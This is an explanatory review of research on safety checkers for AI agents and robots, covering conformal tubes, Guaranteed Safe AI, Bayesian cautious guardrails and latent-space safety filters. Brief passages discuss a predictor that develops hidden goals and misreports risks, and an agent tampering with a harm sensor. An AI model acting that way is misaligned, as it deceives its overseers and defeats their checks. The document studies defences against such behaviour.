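*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest test of tubes themselves. Its method, SLS², plans from camera images, which a network compresses into a short list of numbers. It sets the tube's width from recorded prediction errors, using the conformal prediction method from the previous section. A second network predicts which compressed states are harmful, and the researchers calibrate that network's errors as well.

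SLS² keeps the total chance of leaving the tube below a chosen level by dividing that level equally between the steps. If the total is 10 percent over 20 steps, each step gets 0.5 percent, and the method needs at least 199 recorded errors to set any finite width.

Nath and colleagues compared SLS² with versions that had the same learned limits but no tubes, using about 35 trials for each task. In one task, a robot arm had to move a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres. The gripper stayed below that height in 94 percent of trials with tubes and 25 to 31 percent without. When two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, they stayed safe in 100 percent of trials with tubes and 69 to 78 percent without. On a simpler arm task, all these versions were safe in every trial. The tubes added less than a tenth of a second to each planning step.

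These effects are large, but 35 trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8 percent. The safety tests also took place in simulation. The researchers tried their planner on real robot arms with a rope, but without the tubes.

### Choosing the disturbance set

All of these guarantees depend on the assumed set of disturbances. Suppose the cart has exact measurements and uses the half correction. If engineers assume that each disturbance is at most b in either direction, the tube extends 2b in each direction. The planning limit is then 1 − 2b, and the largest planned push is 0.3 − b.

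If the assumed set of disturbances is too small, the guarantee fails. Suppose engineers assume disturbances of at most 0.1, but they can reach 0.2. The error can then approach 0.4, so a cart following a plan to stay at 0.8 can approach 1.2. Two bad steps in a row can move it to 1.0 and then to 1.1, past the wall at 1. The planner may give no warning, because it can find a valid starting point within 0.2 of the cart's real position until the cart has passed the wall. If disturbances exceed 0.3, no allowed push can cancel them, and the cart can drift without limit.

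A set that is too large makes the system useless. If engineers assume 0.3 to be safe, the planning limit falls to 0.4 and corrections may need the entire input. That leaves no input for planned pushes, so the cart can't make any planned move. In a safety filter, an oversized set causes false blocks.

Engineers can derive the disturbance set from physical knowledge, measure it, or start with a generous guess and shrink it using data. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) takes the last approach. It starts with a set known to be large enough and finds the smallest scaled-down copy, shifted if necessary, that contains every disturbance recorded so far. It then scales the original tube in the same way instead of recalculating it. If a later disturbance falls outside the learned set, the method enlarges the set.

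The paper also gives the number of records needed for a chosen level of reliability. With probability at least 1 − γ, the next disturbance has at most a chance ε of falling outside the learned set if the number of records is at least

(1/ε) × 1.58 × (ln(1/γ) + n),

where n is the number of state variables. For the cart, with ε at 1 percent and γ at 0.1 percent, this comes to about 1,250 records. With a 1 percent chance per step, at least one disturbance outside the set is still likely within 100 steps. Many such disturbances would do no harm, because the cart comes close to the edge of its tube only after several large disturbances in the same direction. But the guarantee for every possible disturbance has become a statement about probabilities, and reducing ε to 0.01 percent would take about 125,000 records.

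The formula also assumes that the disturbances are independent and always follow the same distribution. Wind might roughly fit this assumption, but a model's own errors often depend on where the system is and what it does. If the cart's model misjudges a slick patch of track, the error is in the same direction every time the cart crosses it. Thousands of records from the rest of the track would produce a small set and a narrow tube, and the plan would then allow the cart to get closest to the wall at a spot that might be slick.

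## What can be guaranteed when nobody knows which model is right?

Robust control depends on engineers knowing how wrong their model can be. Two lines of research try to give guarantees without settling which model is right. One uses a single model loose enough to allow whatever the real system might do. The other keeps many candidate models and relies on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible given the evidence. Both need the truth to lie among the possibilities they consider.

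### Sound without being exact

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the first approach, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The agent can remain a black box.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. An over-approximation allows every outcome the real system can produce, and usually more. Let F(s, a) be the set of next states that the model allows after action a in state s. The model is sound if the real next state is always in this set. If a checker with a sound model approves an action only when every state in the set is harmless, the real outcome must be harmless too. To look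 further ahead, the checker applies F to every state in the set, and the real path stays inside the predicted set at each step. The tubes in the previous section work this way.

Suppose the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, and the engineers' best estimate is that its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second. It would then stop after 0.67 metres. If the brakes actually slow it by only 2.2, the cart needs 0.91 metres, and a checker that uses the best estimate could let it hit the wall. A sound model might give only a range for the braking, from 2 to 4, which puts the stopping distance between 0.5 and 1.0 metres. The range is less precise than the estimate but contains the true value, so a checker that requires 1.0 metres of free track is safe.

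The drawback is that this checker also blocks some safe actions. With 0.8 metres of track left, it would block the push even if the brakes were as good as the best estimate. Soundness rules out false approvals if the specification is right, but only a more exact model can reduce the number of false blocks.

The same idea can handle people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person, without saying how likely each one is, and having the verifier check all of them. A model can combine these sets with probabilities. For instance, it could assign a probability to a brake failure but only list what a pedestrian might do.

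Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers could build it successfully.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test against models written by experts |
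| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

SafePred and the other language-model checkers described earlier are at level 1. A single system can mix levels, such as a very rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Verifiers have a similar scale, from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and a strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where the verifier can run for a limited time and still report how much it has left unchecked.

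### What the critics dispute

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers several critics, including Andrew Dickson, who argues that any proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose developers had a guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer.

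The reply accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Every approach to AI safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and this one makes them explicit.

This is a good answer to the complaint that models are never exact. But someone still has to show that the model is sound, and a proof inside the model can't do that, because soundness is a claim about the world. If damp rails reduce the cart's braking to 1.5, it needs 1.33 metres to stop, and a proof that assumes 1.0 metres no longer holds. The reply's own example of a useful simplification has this weakness. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat. The robot could beat most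 people, but nobody had certified a limit on the simulation's error.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow for a checker, because it has to cover every route to harm, while a planner only needs to predict one route that works.

Dickson also argues that a guarantee would need detailed data about the starting state, which rarely exist. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. According to the reply, only exact predictions need complete data. For example, engineers who know only that the cart's speed is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres per second can allow 1.10 metres for stopping.

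The reply applies this reasoning to viruses. To rule out infection, a checker could model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if none of these interactions could let it into a cell. The checker wouldn't have to simulate a human body. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

A range of values works well for a quantity the modellers know about, but it can't cover one they left out. In the earlier deletion example, the checker had no variable for links between folders, so no margin on the folder's size or date would have prevented the loss.

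Dickson expects guarantees to last for "short periods" at best. The reply argues that this can be enough if the system keeps renewing its guarantee and shuts down or switches to a safe mode when it can't. In one version of the simplex architecture, where a trusted controller stands by to take over, the verifier has to check only about two steps ahead. That is enough for the cart, because it can still brake, but not for harm that appears much later, as when an agent deletes log files and nobody misses them until an audit.

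Guarantees for short periods also combine into a weaker guarantee for the whole period, because small chances of error accumulate, as they do in long predictions. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, if the world model has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that a plan is safe for 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37 percent chance that the plan is safe. Renewing the proof every few steps does not by itself stop the chance of error from accumulating.

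Part of the dispute is about what advocates promise. Dickson thinks they expect proofs of zero failures, and would find formal models more reasonable as a source of rough failure rates. The reply describes guarantees in between, such as a proof that a component has at most a 1 percent chance of overheating. It limits the approach to systems that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

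### Trusting the most cautious plausible model

Over-approximation requires someone who knows the system well enough to say what it can't do. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start instead with a list of candidate models and a stream of data. They compare the models to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the right member's prediction, whereas a majority vote can go wrong if the right member is in the minority.

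Some models fit the data better than others. Each model starts with a prior probability, its weight before any data arrive. Every observation raises the weight of the models that predicted it well and lowers the weight of the rest. The updated weight is the model's posterior probability. Suppose four models evaluate a proposed action as follows.

| Model | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
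|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is a 3.8 percent chance of harm. If the checker allows up to 5 percent, it approves the action.

The cautious rule ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps each model whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.05, model D needs 5 percent and has 2, so the rule drops it. Model C needs 4.9 percent and has 8, so it stays. The checker uses the highest prediction among the models it kept, which is 20 percent, and blocks the action. With α at 0.01, model D would also stay and the estimate would be 90 percent.

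Let P(true) be the prior probability of the true model, and let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × P(true),

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance predicted by any kept model. This holds for every action at every step. The observations may depend on each other, which is important because an agent's own choices determine much of what it sees.

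The proof relies on data generated by the true model rarely counting heavily against that model. With such data, the expected value of 1 divided by the true model's posterior never rises from one observation to the next. By a standard inequality, the posterior then has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ × P(true). As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is also above α, so the rule keeps the true model.

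Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations. With enough data, the model with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm gives a valid upper limit. But the result doesn't establish how many observations are enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent.

### The exploding bandit

The condition on α makes the rule very cautious. With 1,024 equally likely models, the true one has a prior of about 0.001. If δ is 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005, so the rule can block an action because of a model with a posterior of one in 20,000.

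Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a bandit problem of this size. In this standard test problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose rewards it doesn't know. There were 10 arms, each with 10 yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features added to the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of listed features it had, and individual rewards varied randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Ten features give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists, and each list was one candidate model.

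If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the limit at roughly the average reward of a typical episode's best arm, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicted with safety. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several levels of permitted risk.

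| Guardrail | How it estimates the chance of an explosion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True model | Uses the hidden list, which a real checker wouldn't have | Almost no explosions when the permitted risk was low enough |
| Average | Averages all the models by posterior | No explosions at low permitted risk, frequent ones at higher levels, and generally less reward than with the true model |
| Cautious rule | Takes the highest prediction among the kept models | Depended strongly on α |
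| Rule for independent data | Uses the model with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm | About as restrictive as the cautious rule with a small α |

With α near 0, the cautious rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising the permitted risk made little difference, because the rule tended to overestimate the danger. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes slightly better or worse.

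The size of the problem explains much of this. At the start, a rule that meets the condition keeps all 1,024 models, including one in which every feature adds to the reward. If every arm looks too dangerous under that model, the episode ends before the agent has learned anything. Pessimistic models also take many steps to rule out. Suppose the true model already has nearly all the posterior, and a rival overestimates one arm's average reward by 1. Each pull of that arm reduces the rival's weight relative to the true model by a factor of about 1.65 on average, so it takes about 20 pulls to reduce it to one in 20,000. If a rival is wrong about a single feature, only pulls of arms with that feature, about half of them, provide evidence against it, and the episode has only 25 steps.

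Even the guardrail with the true model allowed many explosions when the permitted risk was 10 percent per action, since that risk can compound to 93 percent over 25 actions.

The researchers also measured how often the cautious rule's upper limit held when the agent chose arms at random. For large values of α, the limit held much more often than the theorem promises. But it was usually too low for actions with a true 50 percent chance of harm. The less dangerous actions raised the overall rate, so the average again hid the errors that matter most.

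### When the true model is not on the list

In the bandit experiment, the true model was always one of the candidates. Bengio and colleagues use a coin-tossing example to show that the posterior may never settle if the true model is missing, and the example also shows what can happen to a checker.

Suppose an action causes harm half the time, but the checker has only two models, which predict harm 30 percent and 70 percent of the time. The models have equal priors, so for a δ of 0.05 the designers might set α at 0.02. Each harmless outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the 30 percent model by 7/3, and each harmful outcome divides them by 7/3. After 53 harmless and 47 harmful outcomes, the odds are (7/3)⁶, or about 161 to 1. The checker then drops the 70 percent model and reports that the chance of harm is at most 30 percent.

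A run of 100 trials has a 31 percent chance of ending with at least 53 harmless outcomes. If the trials continue, the odds keep swinging from one model to the other, so the checker is certain to make this mistake eventually. Its designers would have expected at most a 5 percent chance of ever making it.

The posterior can converge even when the true model is not among the candidates. With independent data, it concentrates on the models whose predictions of the data as a whole are closest to the truth. But such a model can still be badly wrong about rare harmful cases. In the earlier example, the straight line fitted almost all the data, yet using it led to the worst action.

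A longer list is more likely to include the true model, but it leaves less prior probability for each one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use an extremely long list in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require it to include a correct model, and argue that this is realistic because their models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. Their prior strongly favours short descriptions. If it halves with every extra bit, a true model that takes 100 bits to describe, or about a dozen typed characters, has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰. Under the cautious rule, α would then have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², which is so low that almost any pessimistic model could block an action.

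Even when the true model is on the list, data may also fail to single it out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare a model of when harm occurs with a model of when a sensor records harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, so no amount of data collected while it works can separate them. Under the second model, an agent that tampers with the sensor looks harmless. With a small enough α, the cautious rule very probably keeps both models until the sensor first fails. It can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if the true model counts tampering as harm.

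Exact posteriors usually take too much computation, so developers would have to train a neural network to estimate them. That network would make errors, which an agent might learn to exploit. The checker would also have to find the most cautious plausible model before each action, which is hard when many models are plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave open these problems and the question of how to limit false blocks.

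### Models built by machine learning

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that anyone can vouch for a model that a system builds through machine learning. A self-driving car uses neural networks to turn camera images into a model of the road and everyone on it. Engineers can't analyse the networks' trained weights the way they analyse ordinary code, and tests cover only a fraction of the situations the car may meet. Engineers can write a guard that simulates each proposed manoeuvre, and prove that the guard works as designed. But the guard relies on the same model of the road, so if the networks have missed a cyclist, it can work as designed and still approve a manoeuvre that hits them.

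Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend guards with simple models of their own. Automatic emergency braking needs little more than a radar and equations for the car's motion. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But such a guard is crude. It can brake when there is no need, brake harder than necessary or cause a collision from behind.

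To reduce these problems, they suggest a middle layer with its own learned model, different from the main one. For example, the main system might classify an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment, but the middle layer could treat the object as a possible hazard much earlier and change lanes. Nobody has to prove that this layer is always right, because it only has to make emergency braking less frequent. However, it helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the main system, which is hard to demonstrate in any particular case.

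Bloomfield and Rushby say large language models have no explicit world model. Developers have since trained some to imitate terminals and websites, with the mixed accuracy described earlier. For output such as computer code, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a separate verifier that tries to prove the program correct and, if the proof fails, sends the language model a counterexample.

### Where the research stands in late 2026

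The largest public effort to develop Guaranteed Safe AI has moved in this direction. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to build "gatekeepers", checkers that would let powerful AI act only with mathematical guarantees, and to show that they work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

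In November 2025, ARIA dropped the £18 million part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon gain many of the necessary abilities. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

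Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is concentrating first on cybersecurity. In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will try to break each verified system.

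Software is a more promising place to start because a program is itself a formal object, so the gap between model and reality is smaller. There is also a precedent in an earlier US programme, where formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But success with software would be little evidence that anyone can build sound models of hospitals or economies. Ammann hopes to extend the work to physical systems later, and expects people will need to audit the specifications and assumptions carefully as AI takes over more of the proving. Dickson likewise thinks modelling and specification are harder than the proofs.

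Bengio has continued the Bayesian line of research at LawZero, a nonprofit launched in June 2025. It began with $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a predictor meant to estimate the chance that another agent's action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high.

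The 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, LawZero's formal safety case, concerns a different danger, that the predictor might develop goals of its own and misreport risks to achieve them. It limits the probability that training produces such a dangerous predictor to

C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The researchers argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

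The paper describes the guardrail as relying on an estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which averages over the models. This is closer to the averaging guardrail in the bandit experiment than to the cautious rule, although the researchers also recommend safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. The safety case explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Its guarantee is relative to the posterior, so it doesn't establish that the data contain enough information for even a perfectly honest predictor to recognise a hazard.

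## Can a checker notice during operation that its model is wrong?

The guarantees in the last two sections mostly depend on assumptions that engineers make before the agent starts work. A checker can also look for signs of model error while the agent works, and become more cautious when it finds them.

Suppose the cart reaches a damp stretch of track. A checker with several trained models could test whether they disagree about where the cart will go next. It could also check whether its estimate of the stopping margin after an action is lower than it expected, or compare the cart's measured position with the position it predicted a moment earlier. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compared filters based on each of these signals and found that the first two can give no warning while the model is badly wrong.

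### Safety filters that work on camera images

These filters are for robots with cameras and, like SLS², plan with compressed images. A network called the encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the proposed action.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter on such a model. A classifier, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is already visible. But failure can be unavoidable well before anyone can see it. The filter therefore also learns a value function,

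V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next latent state after action a. Like ReGuard's margin, V assumes that the robot does its best to stay safe from now on. The filter approves an action if V of the predicted next state is above a small threshold. Otherwise the fallback takes over and chooses the action that keeps V highest.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In an example run, V turned negative at step 14, when the other blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't report a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 percent and raised successes from 64 to 80 percent.

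The value function learns entirely from runs that the world model generates, so it inherits the model's mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues note that the robot is only guaranteed to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". When they left right turns out of a simulated car's training data, the filter judged failure unavoidable wherever only a right turn could avoid the obstacle, which causes false blocks. Other mistakes cause false approvals. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a world model whose training data never showed a car entering a danger zone. When the car drove into the zone in a generated run, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place outside.

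The encoder can also cause the state aliasing described earlier. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. A warning signal computed from the latent state can't distinguish them either.

### Disagreement between models

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds several networks that each predict the next latent state and how much it will vary at random. It measures their disagreement as

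u = H(pooled prediction) − average H(individual predictions),

where H is a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If every network predicts the same wide range, u is zero, because the spread reflects randomness that all of them have learned. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, u is large, which suggests that they lacked data. UNISafe counts any step with u above a threshold as a failure when it trains the value function, so the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

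The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the method that SLS² uses to set the width of its tubes. For example, with 99 scores recorded under normal conditions, the threshold could be the 95th smallest. If the next score comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the threshold. This works for scores with any distribution, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases wouldn't change their probabilities. Steps within a run depend on each other, so Seo and colleagues rank whole runs instead.

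The calibration runs all come from familiar conditions, so the guarantee limits how often the filter flags a familiar step as unfamiliar, but not how many unfamiliar steps it misses.

In simulation, Seo and colleagues had a robot arm pull out the middle block of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished runs | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
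| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a measure that also reacts to randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Disagreement clearly helped here, although UNISafe overrode the agent far more often. Separating randomness from ignorance also mattered, because the measure in the last row, which doesn't separate them, prevented few additional failures and left many more runs unfinished.

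Disagreement between predictions tracks actual error well in some tests and poorly in others. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five separately trained versions of one model on a simulated running robot. For actions like those in the training data, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68. For random actions, which the training data covered least, it was 0.03, so disagreement was almost no guide to error. In tests on two other types of model, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) also found disagreement useful in one robotic world model, where its correlation with error was at least 0.58 among predictions of the same length.

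Disagreement between models also doesn't reveal errors that they all share, as in the earlier straight-line example. *Wrong Together* (2026) found that shared error made up 58 percent of the variance in the errors of models that simulate how people answer questions. The figure may be quite different for robot models.

Disagreement can also fail to reveal errors in long predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the design behind Dreamer, a widely used family of world models for camera images. On four simulated movement tasks, they had the models predict 50 steps ahead, then carried out the same actions in the simulator. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen for familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing.

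The likely reason is that the imagined runs drifted towards situations common in the training data, where the networks agree. Berger and colleagues base this explanation partly on plots of the predicted paths and describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. The models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions actually earned. A checker with this fault could predict that a dangerous plan would end in a familiar, safe situation, without its networks disagreeing at any step.

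### Signals from within a single model

A checker can get similar warnings without training extra networks. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on video from 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of plausible-looking error. The encoder sometimes replaced an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, for example by drawing the walls of a different maze. Some predictions hardly changed when the action changed. Others contained impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point.

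In tests, three signals available before the agent acts each had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the quality of the predicted video. The first is how far a predicted latent state ends up from the original after it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts during the later stages of its calculation, and the third is how much it varies between random seeds.

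That is a strong result, but the test used new recordings of tasks the model had been trained on, and it measured errors in the images rather than harm the checker missed. A small error in a car's predicted position barely changes the image but can cause the checker to miss a collision.

Hansen and Wang conclude that such errors come mainly from missing data, and they used one of the signals to choose which data to collect. On ten new tasks, 50 runs per task raised the average score from 0.28 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same number of expert runs raised it to 0.36.

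*MEND* (2026) describes another detector that needs no labels. It scores the predicted latent state patch by patch, so it can show which part of the scene is suspect. A detector that uses only the predicted state can miss a wrong prediction that looks ordinary, such as the car that jumps to safety. In one of Seo and colleagues' tests, a filter recognised 56 percent of unsafe states when it measured only how unusual the state was, and 87 percent when it used the action as well.

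The signals described so far depend only on the models and their current inputs. If the track has become slippery since training but looks the same, nothing would cause these signals to change.

### Inconsistency in the checker's own estimates

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, present ACoFi, a filter that does use what happens after each action. Before the action, it estimates the resulting safety value, Q. Afterwards, it encodes the new image and calculates a revised estimate, R. Its error score is

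s = max(Q − R, 0),

so only overestimates count. If Q was 5 and R is 3, the score is 2. ACoFi keeps a record of these scores and raises its threshold for approving actions when recent estimates have been too optimistic.

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car whose speed varied at random between zero and twice the normal value. The car averaged 3.8 unsafe steps per run with a fixed threshold and 2.0 with ACoFi. In a harder driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the average was 140 with the fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at a setting comparable to the one Cao and Bansal later used. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached in that task, from 5.9 per run without a filter to about 1.2.

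In these counts, Huriot and colleagues classed a step as unsafe if the learned value function rated it unsafe, whether or not the car hit something. If the value function was wrong, both the filter and its evaluation could have missed the same danger.

The new image affects ACoFi's score only through the learned value of the new state. If the value function comes from a faulty world model, Q and R can both be wrong and still agree. Vakalis found a related problem in five sizes of one released model, all of which predicted rewards with little error. The largest was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting how actions affected the robot's movement, and it performed very poorly when used for planning. The result covers only one task and one family of models, but it shows that a model can predict rewards accurately and still get cause and effect wrong.

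### Measuring the gap between prediction and observation

Cao and Bansal's filter instead checks the world model's predictions against what happened. At each step, it encodes the new observation into a latent state z and compares this with the state ẑ that the model had predicted. The error is the distance between them,

e = ‖z − ẑ‖.

The filter adds this error to its record and uses the record to choose a radius q. It then predicts the result of the next proposed action and considers every latent state within q of that prediction. The lowest value of V among these states determines whether the action passes. If the cart's predicted margin is 30 centimetres and recent errors lead to a radius of 10, the filter uses a margin of 20. With a radius of 40, the worst case is a 10-centimetre overrun, so the fallback takes over.

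This resembles a tube whose width changes with experience. A latent state has many dimensions, though, so the filter can't test every point within the radius. It searches step by step for lower values of V and may miss the lowest one. It also considers some latent states that don't correspond to any possible situation, which can cause false blocks.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) for data whose behaviour changes over time. Ordinary conformal prediction would set the radius to leave out a fixed share α of errors. The adaptive version replaces α with a running value αₜ and updates it after each step:

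αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. Cao and Bansal use an α of 0.2 and a λ of 0.05. Each miss then lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens later sets, and each hit raises it by 0.01, which lets them shrink. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

Five misses in a row from the starting value would bring αₜ to zero and make the radius infinite, so the filter would block everything. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius at q_max. For each of 100 calibration runs of the simulated robot arm, they found the error that only 10 percent of steps exceeded. They set q_max to be at or above this error in about 95 percent of the runs. The filter starts each run with the radius at q_max and becomes less strict as evidence comes in.

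The encoder infers the current state from both the new image and the model's prediction, so the comparison isn't fully independent of the model. This dependence could hide part of an error.

### The car that moves 1.5 times too fast

Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs at normal speed, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In their example, the car enters the zone at step 10.

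UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed, and the car collided. All of its networks were trained on runs at normal speed, so they made similar, wrong predictions of how far the car would go. Cao and Bansal also mapped the score across the car's possible positions and directions. It stayed below the alarm threshold and did not differ noticeably between the slippery zone and the rest.

ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone because the revised safety estimates were no lower than the earlier ones. The threshold therefore didn't rise, and this car collided too. ACoFi had handled random speed changes in its developers' tests, but the speed in those tests was as likely to fall as to rise. Those tests also measured success with the same learned value function that the filter used.

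The gap between predicted and observed states grew sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. Cao and Bansal's filter widened its error set, the worst-case value fell, and the fallback steered the car away in time. This experiment shows how the signals differ but does not provide failure rates.

### The simulated arm and the tomato

In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model was trained on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Cao and Bansal tested the filters under normal conditions and then with two kinds of added mismatch. They changed the time step of the model's predictions from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, and fed the model observations up to four steps old.

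Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. With the added mismatch, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original latent filter. UNISafe failed even less often but frequently left the task unfinished. It treats states in which the networks disagree as unsafe, and the arm kept entering such states, so the fallback took over repeatedly until the robot stalled.

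Cao and Bansal's filter doesn't avoid states merely because they are unfamiliar. After its fallback pulled the arm away from the vase, the safety value could recover and the agent could continue. More runs went unfinished than under normal conditions, partly because the agent had never learned to resume after an interruption. An unfinished run is still better than a broken vase, but operators may turn off a filter that often keeps the agent from finishing.

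In the hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan toward a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed outside the bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. The failed recordings tested whether a filter could prevent the failure, and the successful ones tested whether it would spoil a good throw.

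| Condition | Failed throws prevented |
|---|---|
| Normal | A substantial number with every filter |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter, few with ACoFi or the original latent filter |
| Observations 10 steps old | Twice as many with Cao and Bansal's filter as with the next best |

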